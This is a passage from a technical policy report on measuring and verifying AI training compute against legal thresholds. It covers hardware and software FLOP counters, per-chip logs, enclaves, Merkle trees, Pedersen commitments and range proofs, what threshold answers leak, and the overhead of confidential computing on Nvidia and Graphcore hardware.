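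Pedersen and colleagues need only two readings, which existing monitoring software collects without slowing the chip. One is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits (Tensor Cores on Nvidia chips) are active. The other is the clock speed, which the chip varies constantly to control heat and power.

Utilisation = share of cycles active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Multiplying utilisation by the peak rate and the running time gives the total FLOP. In tests on single matrix multiplications, the measured utilisation was usually within two percentage points of the true value once the researchers had corrected for padding. Padding occurs because the chip processes matrices in fixed-size tiles and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. It typically adds 2–3% to the count for large matrices with convenient dimensions.

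Measurements from the counters and the training software matched less closely in real training. Across 608 jobs on H100s, their utilisation figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, when typical utilisation was 25%. The gap was below five points for every group of jobs with 768 or more chips. In a month-long run on 6,144 newer chips, the two figures agreed to within one point on average. If true utilisation in the hypothetical run were 40% and the count were off by two points, the total would be wrong by 5%, while an estimate from chip time would be wrong by 150%.

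The method ignores arithmetic done outside the Tensor Cores, which is negligible in normal training. A developer could try to hide training there, but it would run at about a sixteenth of the speed, because the H100's ordinary circuits perform 256 operations per cycle in each computing unit, compared with 4,096 for the Tensor Cores.

Ansari rates this design as the cheapest of the three and the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Pedersen and colleagues collected their readings on clusters whose operator had no reason to falsify them. A verifier can't simply take the same readings inside Nvidia's enclaves, because confidential mode switches the counters off.

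### A counter in the training software

Many developers also count computation in software. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on training models that simulate atoms, reports about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 1,000 training steps, counted with a tool in the PyTorch training library. Other training software calculates the FLOP count from the model's dimensions and the number of tokens. In a monitoring scheme, the counting code would run inside an attested enclave and sign its total.

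This approach needs no new chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained. They expected such records to be quick to deploy and perhaps secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not secure against a sophisticated opponent that has the machines in its possession.

A software count can also be wrong without any cheating. Pedersen and colleagues investigated a 288-chip job that appeared to be one of the most efficient at Nvidia. Its reported utilisation was 54%, but the hardware counters measured 26%. The model compressed its data before passing it to some of its layers, and the training software calculated the work as if the data were still full size, which inflated its FLOP count about threefold. In another group of jobs, the software treated several kinds of layer as identical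 and reported a utilisation of 25% instead of 16%.

Both errors overstated the count, but a formula that left out some layers would understate it, and a developer with a secret architecture could cause this deliberately. One remedy that Petrie and Aarne discuss is to let developers use the accelerators only through a limited set of approved commands that would count the computation. Developers would then have to adapt their code, and they might have to wait for new commands before they could train new kinds of model.

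Chip time can serve as a check on the software. If the developer of the hypothetical run reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the EU's threshold, the 25 million chip-hours would imply a utilisation of 10%. That would look suspicious but would not prove fraud, because some of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined had utilisation nearly as low. Jobs on 5,888 chips averaged just under 14%, and those on 1,536 chips about 12%.

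### From many chips to one run

To get the total for a run, a verifier has to know which chips took part. The developer could claim that most of a data centre was answering customers' questions when all of it was training one model, or it could present successive parts of one long run as separate projects.

Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a signed receipt to every result that leaves a chip. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, its receipt records all three amounts. Receipts accompany the data from the initial random weights to the finished model, so the final receipt covers all the computation that could have influenced the model. The system could then reduce the total to a yes-or-no answer before the verifier received anything.

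A receipt with only a running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. In large training runs, chips exchange results at every step, so the error would grow quickly.

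Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate figure for each chip:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and starts that session's count at zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every session that has contributed and the latest known count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.

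After the exchange between A and B, both chips list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The sum is correct however often they exchange data. Each entry takes less than 30 bytes, so a log for all 16,384 chips would take less than half a megabyte. A full record of every instruction in the hypothetical run would take about 900 terabytes, at Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes per second per chip.

Data from outside the system is harder to account for. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export the weights and bring them back in as "training data" for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest hashing all incoming data and requiring an auditor to confirm where it came from. Alternatively, an auditor could confirm only that the data existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 in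 stages. The system could let in small amounts of unexplained data as long as it kept a running total.

The logs also depend on every participating chip having an interlock. Chips that someone leaves out of the scheme altogether raise a separate problem.

### What belongs in the total

Even with an accurate meter, measuring training compute requires defining it, and some choices in the definition change the total by more than the meter's error.

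If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the number of operations stays the same but the chip time can fall by half. A count based on chip time can therefore understate the 8-bit run unless the verifier uses the chip's higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The Tensor Core counter used by Pedersen and colleagues does not record the format, so an hour at 40% utilisation on an H100 could mean 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP or twice that. A meter based on this counter would need a separate record of the format. A meter that counts only floating-point work would also miss the integer operations that New York counts.

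A count can also include or exclude repeated work. The backward half of each training step needs the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward half. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward half raises the six in the standard formula to eight, and the hypothetical run from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Hardware counters include this repetition, but the usual software figures leave it out. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula could therefore exceed the EU's threshold on a hardware meter, even though the repetition does not improve the model.

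Failed work raises a similar problem. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* points out that the final run is the last step of a long process, and that companies also use computation for experiments and for models they never release. The European Commission leaves failed experiments out of the total, so a meter covering a whole data centre would need a way to subtract them. It is less clear whether failures within a run should count. Suppose the hypothetical run goes wrong on day 20 and the developer returns to a copy of the weights saved on day 15. The five lost days used about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP but contributed nothing to the finished model. Each FlexHEG count starts when a chip powers on, so the logs would include those days unless the developer restarted the chips before loading the old copy.

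Training now involves more than pre-training, the first stage, in which a model reads text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training computation when the EU drafted its law, but later stages have since grown. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training favours the better ones. Writing an answer takes only the forward part of a training step, or about two operations per weight per token. If the hypothetical model wrote a trillion tokens this way, it would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP. On the chip, this work looks much like answering customers, so a meter can distinguish the two only by tracing whether the answers later helped to change the weights.

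When one model writes training data for another, FlexHEG's logs could also miss some of the discarded samples that the Commission counts, because the logs of unused data never reach the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should also include the training of the larger model that wrote the data. FlexHEG would include it automatically if the data arrived with its log, so the total for a small model trained on the hypothetical model's answers would start at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Similarly, the Commission counts the original model's training compute as well as the computation used for compression in a compressed model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

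Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of the hypothetical model's compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could add 1.1 × 10^25 without becoming a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the guidelines set substitute thresholds for companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure. For the one-third test, a meter would have to report the new computation separately and identify the starting weights. A hash of the weights could link them to an earlier signed total.

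### How long the hardware would take

Published estimates of the development time depend mostly on whether the design needs new chips. In April 2024, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggested that a firmware change might let existing accelerators support a simpler licensing scheme within a year. This assumed that the accelerators already had certain security features, as public documents suggested the H100 did. An interim report on FlexHEG, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024), gave an estimate of "several years" for research and development.

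Petrie and Aarne gave a more detailed estimate in April 2025. They allowed one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too slow for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, so work begun in April 2025 would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

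In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas that have no working prototype. He cited an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment because companies planned to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030. They estimated that new chips would arrive too late, which left only software, firmware and parts that operators can add to existing servers.

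## Reporting only whether a threshold was passed

Each of the 16,384 accelerators in the hypothetical run would produce its own count. The verifier needs to know whether the counts add up to more than the threshold, and the developer would like to reveal nothing else, not even the total. Neither side would trust the other to add the counts, so they could use a small program that both have read and that runs in an enclave.

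### A composite protocol

The illustrative protocol below combines ideas from several proposals with standard cryptography. It assumes that each chip already has a reliable meter.

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a policy, which sets the threshold, what counts towards it, the reporting dates and a version number. Both read the source code of the adding program, and each compiles it separately to confirm that they get the same hash.
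2. The verifier checks an attestation from every accelerator and enters the chip's public key in a register.
3. At the end of each day, the meter on each chip signs a record with the chip's identity, the run's label, the date and the number of FLOP since the last record.
4. The operator adds the records to an append-only log and sends the verifier one hash that fixes the log's contents.
5. On a reporting date, the verifier sends a nonce.
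6. The adding program checks the signatures, confirms that the records match the hash the verifier holds, and looks for missing records. It then adds up the run's counts and compares the sum with the threshold.
7. The enclave signs a short message with one bit, meaning "above" or "not above", together with the date, the policy version, the log's hash and the nonce.

In the hypothetical run, each chip's daily record would show about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP, and all the chips together would add 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP a day. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the report would read "not above" after 17 days and "above" after 18. The verifier would not see the daily figures or the total.

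The idea of the log comes from Gloria Z, who suggests that AI services running in enclaves record the computing resources each job uses and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. She proposes this for finished models, but the same log would work for training. Petrie and Aarne compare automated checks of this kind to a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

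The verifier would read the adding program to check that it adds correctly and that the measurement covers the policy, including the threshold, while the developer would check that it leaks nothing. A message of a few hundred bytes cannot carry 800 gigabytes of weights, but it could carry a 32-byte key, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights could then read them. The message therefore needs a fixed format with no spare room. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, makes the stricter requirement for its own design that confidential data never leave the monitored site, even encrypted. In the composite protocol, only attestations, hashes and the signed answer leave.

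The verifier can check timing without relying on the server's clock. It notes when each log hash arrives, so the records behind that hash must have existed by then, and its nonce lets it reject an old answer.

Someone could discover a security flaw during a run. Gloria Z argues that once a vendor has patched a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines with the older firmware as insecure. If Nvidia released a patch on day 30 of the hypothetical run, the records up to then, totaling 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would be signed by firmware the verifier no longer trusted. The policy could let the verifier replace them with the upper limit from chip time, 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer would hardly accept the higher figure for a flaw it did not cause.

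*AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a format for signed messages of this type, called receipts, which a program signs inside an enclave. The draft standardises how to check a receipt but not how to check the enclave's attestation, which is a separate step. Each receipt covers a single request to a finished model. A training total would need chains of receipts and links to public logs, which the draft leaves for later versions.

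### A log that nobody can rewrite

A Merkle tree reduces the whole log to one hash. The operator hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

A change to any record changes the root. One day's 16,384 records take 14 rounds of pairing, since 16,384 is 2^14. Over 64 days the run produces 2^20 records, a little over a million, and the root is still 32 bytes long.

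To prove that a record is in the log, the operator supplies it along with the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier uses them to recalculate the path up to the root. For the full log, the operator must supply 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes.

The verifier can also check that the developer has only added to the log. If R1 is the root for day 1 and R2 is the root for day 2, the root for both days is H(R1 ‖ R2). The verifier received R1 on the first evening, so it asks for R2, calculates the combined hash and compares it with the new root. If the developer had since lowered a count from day 1, the two hashes would differ.

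Each record must also contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could work out the count from its hash by guessing. The record's format must be specified exactly. Gloria Z warns that a loosely specified hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash. Similarly, a logged count without a unit could mean 34,560 trillion FLOP or a thousand times as much.

A developer could keep two logs and show one to the European Commission and the other to California. The regulators would notice if they compared the logs' root hashes.

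### When no report arrives

Lucid Computing, a start-up that makes attestation software, acknowledges in *Confidential Computing & TEEs* that an attacker can stop an enclave from running but can't read its data. In a monitoring scheme, the developer or operator can block a report by cutting the power or the network connection. The developer knows its own total well enough to predict an "above" report and could stage a breakdown just before it. A missing report must therefore count as "above" once a short deadline for repairs has passed.

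The same rule would be too harsh for individual chips. Some of the 16,384 accelerators will fail during a 64-day run, and one broken chip should not change the answer to "above". The policy could instead assume that a chip with no record for a day worked at its peak rate all day, which comes to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. If 1% of the records were missing, the hypothetical run's total would rise by about 1.5%. If the developer withheld every record, the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^25. Occasional breakdowns would therefore raise the total only slightly, and hiding records would never lower it. A missing record doesn't show which run the chip was working on, so the policy would have to count the assumed FLOP toward the developer's largest run.

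Restarts also need a rule, because a chip that began a new series of records after each restart could drop the old ones. Lucid's *Technical Glossary* describes a method in which a restarted Lucid enclave gets a new signing key, and the first record signed with that key includes the hash of the last record signed with the old one. A verifier can follow the chain across the restart and check whether any records are missing.

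Petrie and Aarne suggest a stronger response to missing reports. If the accelerators need licences to keep working, each renewal could depend on auditors having received evidence of compliance. This would give developers a strong reason to keep reporting. But a network fault or a verifier's refusal to renew could halt a lawful run.

### Adding the counts without an enclave

The adding enclave is one more program to review and one more machine to trust. Cryptography offers a replacement, based on commitments that anyone can add together without learning what is in them. Torben Pedersen published the method in 1991. The meter picks a random number r and commits to its count x by calculating

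C = g^x h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and all calculations are modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime matters. Multiplying two commitments adds the counts inside them:

C1 × C2 = g^(x1 + x2) h^(r1 + r2)

A small example uses the prime 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. A count of 3 with r = 4 gives 2^3 × 3^4 = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. A count of 5 with r = 2 gives 288, which leaves 12. Multiplying the two remainders gives 48, which leaves 2. Committing directly to the total count of 8, with r = 6, also leaves 2.

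The commitment 4 doesn't reveal the count of 3, because other pairs of numbers give the same result. A count of 0 with r = 3 gives 27, which also leaves a remainder of 4. With such a small prime, the developer could find that second pair and claim that its count was 0. To do this with a prime of more than 600 digits, the developer would have to find the power of g that equals h, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on today's computers. The parties must choose h so that neither already knows this power, for example by deriving it from the hash of a public sentence.

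A large quantum computer could find the power and use it to forge commitments. It still could not recover the counts from old commitments, because each commitment is consistent with every possible count. Encrypted records lack this protection, because anyone who later obtained the key could read them.

In this version of the protocol, each meter signs a commitment instead of a readable count. The verifier multiplies the run's million or so commitments and gets a commitment C to the total X. The developer knows X, and uses a range proof to show that it does not exceed the threshold T:

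1. The verifier calculates g^T ÷ C, which is a commitment to the difference T − X.
2. The developer writes T − X as a binary number and commits to each digit separately.
3. The developer proves that each of these commitments contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which.
4. The verifier checks that the digits, each multiplied by its power of two, combine to give the commitment from the first step.

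The fixed number of digits is essential because, in this arithmetic, a negative difference turns into a positive number far too long to fit in 40 binary digits. If the meters count in units of 10^15 FLOP, California's threshold is 10^11 units and the hypothetical run is 3.6 × 10^10. The difference of 6.4 × 10^10 fits in 36 binary digits, so the developer can prove that the run is not above the threshold. It cannot do the same for the EU's threshold, where the difference is negative. Practical systems use elliptic curves, which work with much shorter numbers, and the whole proof then takes up less than a kilobyte.

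The range proof replaces only the adding enclave. The chips still need trustworthy meters, since a developer who could create its own commitments would commit to smaller counts. The method also works best for simple sums. An enclave can apply complicated rules, such as leaving out failed experiments, by running a longer program, but a cryptographic proof of the same rules would be much harder to design. Unlike an adding enclave, the range proof also requires the verifier to handle every commitment itself, which lets it see how many chips reported for the run and on which days.

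### What the answers reveal

A single answer reveals little, but a verifier that can choose a new threshold after each answer can work out the run's total compute. Suppose it knows only that the run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. It first asks about the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, 10^25.5 (about 3.16 × 10^25) FLOP, and then keeps halving the range that contains the total in the same way.

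| Questions answered | What the verifier knows about the hypothetical run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP |
| 2 | 3.16 × 10^25 to 1.78 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 3.16 × 10^25 to 4.87 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 3.52 × 10^25 to 3.92 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 3.52 × 10^25 to 3.62 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 3.595 × 10^25 to 3.619 × 10^25 |

After k questions, the top of the range is 10^(3/2^k) times the bottom. After ten questions, this ratio is 1.007, so the verifier knows the total to within 1%. If it also knew that the model had 400 billion parameters, it could work out that the developer had used 15.0 to 15.1 trillion training tokens.

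Even with one fixed threshold, daily answers reveal how fast the developer trains. If the verifier knows when the hypothetical run started and sees the answer change between day 17 and day 18, it can divide the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the elapsed time to get a rate between 6.4 and 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The true rate is 6.55 × 10^18. If the site's power use drops after 64 days, the verifier can multiply the rate by that time and estimate the total at 3.6 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the rate by the chips' combined peak rate gives a utilisation of 39–42%, which would tell a competitor how efficient the developer's software is.

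The reports contain information besides the answers. The attestations show the number and model of the chips, and gaps in the records show how often the chips fail. Gloria Z points out that the timing and volume of network traffic can expose sensitive information even when the contents are encrypted. A verifier who learned the chip-hours from the log could calculate an upper limit on the run's computation without asking any questions.

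### Restricting the questions

The simplest protection is to write the threshold into the measured policy, so that changing it requires the developer's agreement. Fixed thresholds reveal far less than adaptive ones. Ten of them, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27, would only place a run in one of eleven bands, each spanning a factor of about 1.9. However, a developer can plan a run to stop just below a known threshold, and the verifier cannot respond quickly if smaller runs turn out to be dangerous. If the parties do lower the threshold, they could apply the new one only to later runs, because applying it to earlier runs could reveal more about them.

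Several verifiers could pool the answers they receive. If they asked about the thresholds used by California, the EU and MIRI's draft treaty, they would learn that the hypothetical run lies between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A limit on the number of questions therefore has to cover all verifiers together.

Fixed reporting dates hide exactly when a run passes the threshold, but they also delay notification. If the hypothetical developer reported only every 30 days, the verifier would learn on day 30 that the run had passed 10^25 FLOP, 12 days after it did so. In those 12 days the run would have added another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the worst case the delay would be almost 30 days, longer than the two weeks that the EU allows for notification. Reports every two weeks would keep the delay within that limit, but they would reveal the training rate to within a factor of two.

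A report could also give a coarse band, such as "below 10^25", "10^25 to 10^26" or "above 10^26". The verifier could then treat the largest runs differently, but it could not tell 1.1 × 10^25 from 9.9 × 10^25. Both bands and single-bit answers hide how close a run came to the threshold, which matters because meters are imprecise. If a meter can be wrong by 5%, a run measured at 9.8 × 10^24 might actually be above 10^25, but the verifier would see only "not above". The adding program could allow for this by increasing every total by 5% before the comparison, but some developers whose runs were just below the threshold would then have to declare them.

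A developer that runs its own data centre can easily limit the number of questions, because each nonce arrives over its network and it can refuse any beyond the agreed number. A developer that rents machines depends on the operator, who might be helping the verifier. The enclave would then need its own tally of questions, stored so that nobody could reset it by restarting the machine. A quota forces the verifier to choose which suspicions to follow up. Quotas have also divided arms-control negotiators. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year, and the two sides never agreed on that number.

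To hide how many chips took part in a run, every registered chip could file a daily record, even when idle. The verifier would learn only the size of the developer's whole fleet, which it already needs to know to notice missing records.

### Lucid Computing's system

Lucid Computing says it is building a system that checks what AI chips are being used for. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, its software will run in enclaves on the chips, determine whether they are training a model or running a particular one, and give the outside world a "simple yes/no". The company's own documents describe a signed receipt longer than one bit, and a test installation rather than a finished product.

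Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to equip two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The system would start from a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" (inference means running a finished model). The operator would supply a signed manifest describing the jobs. Enclaves on the CPUs and GPUs would attest the software and the loaded model. A separate control board would check the server's firmware and sign measurements of its power use, and a programmable network card would record traffic patterns but not contents. Another machine inside the cluster, the "Assurance Node", would compare this evidence with the manifest, apply the agreed policy and issue a receipt linked by hash to the previous one.

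Lucid and Amodo call this approach structured transparency in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The parties agree in advance on which facts an outsider can check and keep everything else private. Amodo is an engineering firm working on a different method, which checks results by repeating parts of the computation.

The three claims that Lucid plans to test first cover where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model is loaded, but not total training compute. Lucid also aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10% against H100 benchmarks. A threshold report could use that estimate, but it could not reliably show whether a run between about 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP had passed the EU's threshold. An operator could avoid adding up a total by claiming that a cluster did "only inference", but that claim could be true even if the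 cluster spent the whole period generating answers for a model that another cluster was training by reinforcement learning.

The company's commercial platform reveals much more than a yes or no. Its "AI Passport" is a signed bundle containing a model's inputs and outputs, the decisions of the programs that check them, and the attestation evidence. That suits a customer who wants proof of how a service handled a request, but a developer with a secret training run would want to report almost none of it. Lucid says the platform is in private alpha, with access by invitation only.

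Lucid says its test installation is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem and that the system cannot verify what happens on undeclared chips. The host institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid expects the work to take 18 months, so for now the design's resistance to a determined operator remains the company's own claim.

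## What has been built and what it costs

Researchers and companies have built systems that do parts of what a threshold report would require. Some train a model inside an enclave, and others certify which test was run on a model or which data it was trained on. Measurements from these systems give an early indication of how much an enclave would slow a training run, although the models trained were tiny by current standards.

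### Training on one Graphcore chip

Vaswani and colleagues tested Graphcore's enclave hardware on 20-, 56- and 110-layer versions of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. They trained each version on 50,000 small photographs, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. Accuracy was the same in both.

The enclave slowed training by 58% for the smallest network and 3% for the largest, but it added about 34 seconds to each. The largest network took 1,089 seconds in normal mode and 1,123 in confidential mode. The published speeds imply that the smallest took about 58 seconds in normal mode and 92 in confidential mode. Setting up the enclave, attesting it and clearing it afterwards accounted for 96% of the extra time. Encryption during training accounted for the other 4%, or a little over a second. At that rate, encryption would add about two hours to a 64-day run.

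However, these tests used little of the encryption circuits' capacity of 32 gigabytes a second. The largest network processed about 2,850 images a second, or at most 35 megabytes a second. A chip in a cluster also has to exchange intermediate results with other chips, but the prototype supported only one chip.

The prototype also lacked two features that a monitor would need. It did not hash the program after decrypting it, so nothing confirmed that the program matched the manifest in the signed report. It also could not resume a job from a saved copy of the weights, which developers of long runs have to do whenever hardware fails.

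The security circuits took up less than 1% of the chip. Vaswani and colleagues found that the Graphcore chip trained the same networks 13 to 17 times faster than an AMD confidential virtual machine with 48 processor cores, even though the early test board ran at a reduced clock speed.

### The cost of Nvidia's confidential mode

Confidential mode should barely slow arithmetic inside an H100, because the GPU's own memory is unencrypted. The slowdown comes when data passes through the bounce buffer on its way in or out, so a program that computes for a long time on little data loses little speed.

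Running a finished language model usually moves little data to and from the accelerator, since a question and its answer take up only a few kilobytes. Nvidia reports that inference in confidential mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed. This figure is the vendor's own best case and does not apply to training.

Published accounts differ on how much overhead confidential computing adds to training. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, write that bounce buffers cause "substantial training overhead" on the H100 and the H200, a later chip of the same generation. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, call the overhead small. They work for Intel and for Manifold Labs, a company that rents out confidential machines.

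Both descriptions may be accurate, because the overhead depends on how much data the chips exchange. Reading the training data adds very little. At four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens of the hypothetical run take up 60 terabytes, which the whole cluster would read at 11 megabytes a second. Exchanging intermediate results involves far more data.

If a chip-hour costs $2, the run's 25 million chip-hours cost $50 million, so a 5% slowdown would add $2.5 million and about three days.

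With the performance counters off, a slowdown would also make chip time a less useful measure of compute. If confidential mode made the hypothetical run more than 11% longer, the upper limit calculated from chip time would rise from 9 × 10^25 FLOP to over 10^26, and the verifier could no longer confirm that the run stayed below California's threshold.

Developers would also lose some functions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, according to Nvidia's operations guide.

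### From one accelerator to a rack

Nvidia's documents show that confidential computing now supports work spread over several GPUs in a single server. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet support work on more than one GPU, a claim he took from the 2025 FlexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues. He concluded that enclaves suited small tasks on a single GPU better than frontier training.

Hopper, the H100's generation, has two confidential modes. In the basic mode, a confidential virtual machine can use only one accelerator. The other, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight accelerators in a server and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia left out encryption on NVLink, its fast connection between accelerators, to improve performance. The attestation covers the switches as well as the accelerators, so a verifier can check the whole group. According to Nertney and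 Mandakolathur, the mode works only on air-cooled servers with exactly this layout.

Blackwell supports up to eight accelerators per virtual machine and encrypts the links between them. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated circuits do this at nearly the full speed of the link. Software support came after the chips. Nvidia's release notes for driver version 580 list the B200, a Blackwell chip, only in single-accelerator mode. An edition of Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its software for confidential containers, lists both single- and multi-accelerator modes for servers with B200 and B300 chips.

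Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the enclave to a whole rack, which Nvidia says is a first. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but the *Supported Platforms* edition lists no hardware newer than Blackwell for the container software.

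| Hardware and mode | Accelerators in one protected group | Links between them | Groups needed for 16,384 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, basic mode | 1 | Not used | 16,384 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | 2,048 |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | 2,048 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | 228 |

The hypothetical run would therefore need hundreds or thousands of protected groups. Ansari's conclusion about frontier training is still persuasive, because someone would have to connect these groups securely across the data centre's network.

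### Joining the groups into a cluster

On Hopper, sending a result to another server would take three encryptions and three decryptions. The accelerator encrypts the result for its virtual machine, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The virtual machine on the other server decrypts it, then encrypts it for its own accelerator, which decrypts it.

To estimate roughly how much data this involves, suppose the developer splits each copy of the hypothetical model across 64 servers with eight accelerators each, and trains 32 copies in parallel on different data. After every step, the copies average their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per weight, each server holds 12.5 gigabytes of corrections and has to send about 24 gigabytes to average them. If each step uses 15 million tokens, the run has a million steps of 5.5 seconds each, so every server has to send more than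 4 gigabytes a second.

Modern processors can encrypt data at that rate. But the servers that share one copy of the model must also pass intermediate results to one another during each step, and a delay on one server can hold up all the others. The total slowdown would depend on how much of this traffic the software could send while the accelerators were computing.

Every server also must pass attestation before it joins, since a single fake server would receive part of the model in readable form. Manifold Labs has built a system that attests many separately owned machines. The company rents out computers whose owners are anonymous, so it assumes that any owner might try to spy on a customer. Each owner receives a virtual machine with an encrypted disk, and a key server releases the disk's key only after Intel's attestation service has approved the machine. The accelerators' report goes into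 a field that the CPU signs, so one signature covers both the CPU and the accelerators.

According to Patidar and colleagues, each machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce. On the same schedule, the 2,048 servers of the hypothetical run would produce about 2.6 million reports in 64 days. Software could check these easily, but each report covers one server and does not show which servers worked on the same model. Independent validators request the reports but must send them to Manifold's own key server for checking.

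Manifold also ties each virtual machine to the owner's internet address to make it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. If the address changes, the disk becomes permanently unreadable and the owner has to request a new virtual machine. A long training run on such a system would need to store copies of its weights somewhere else.

Failed hardware adds more work. If one of the eight accelerators in a Hopper server breaks, the operator has to shut down the virtual machine that uses all eight, which destroys its encryption keys. A replacement server then has to pass attestation, receive new keys and load a saved copy of the weights. Suppose this happens every four hours, or 384 times during the run, and the other servers have to wait each time. If secure restarts each took 34 seconds longer than ordinary ones, as measured on the Graphcore chip, they would add less than four hours in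 total.

At a restart, the operator could also supply an old copy of the weights and so undo part of the training. Graphcore's design prevents this by numbering the saved copies and the restarts, and encrypting the copies with a new key after each restart. Vaswani and colleagues had not yet built this part of the design.

None of these systems has trained a model of frontier size. The largest Graphcore network had fewer than two million parameters, and the language models that Ge and colleagues used had about 350 million. The hypothetical model is more than a thousand times larger than either. Ansari wrote in April 2026 as though enclaves that cover a whole cluster were still to come. A developer could have trained a large model in enclaves without announcing it. The published measurements don't show what training at that scale would cost.

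### A CPU enclave that checks ordinary GPUs

Many accelerators have no enclave, including Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. In September 2026, Ge and colleagues published a design for a system in which an enclave on the CPU checks the computations of such chips. The system certifies that a developer used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data.

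The usual method limits how far each example can change the weights in a training step, then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might leave it out and claim otherwise. In the new system, the enclave keeps the official copy of the weights and adds the noise itself. The GPU calculates the corrections to the weights, which takes most of the work, and submits them. Only then does the enclave decide at random whether to repeat the calculation. If it repeats each step with probability p, the chance of catching a developer who falsifies M steps is:

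P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.1, a developer who falsifies 40 steps gets caught 98.5% of the time.

CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so the enclave cannot require identical results. A fixed tolerance would let a developer falsify every step slightly. The enclave therefore adds up the discrepancies and stops the training if the total grows too large. When a single discrepancy looks unusual, the enclave repeats the calculation at higher precision.

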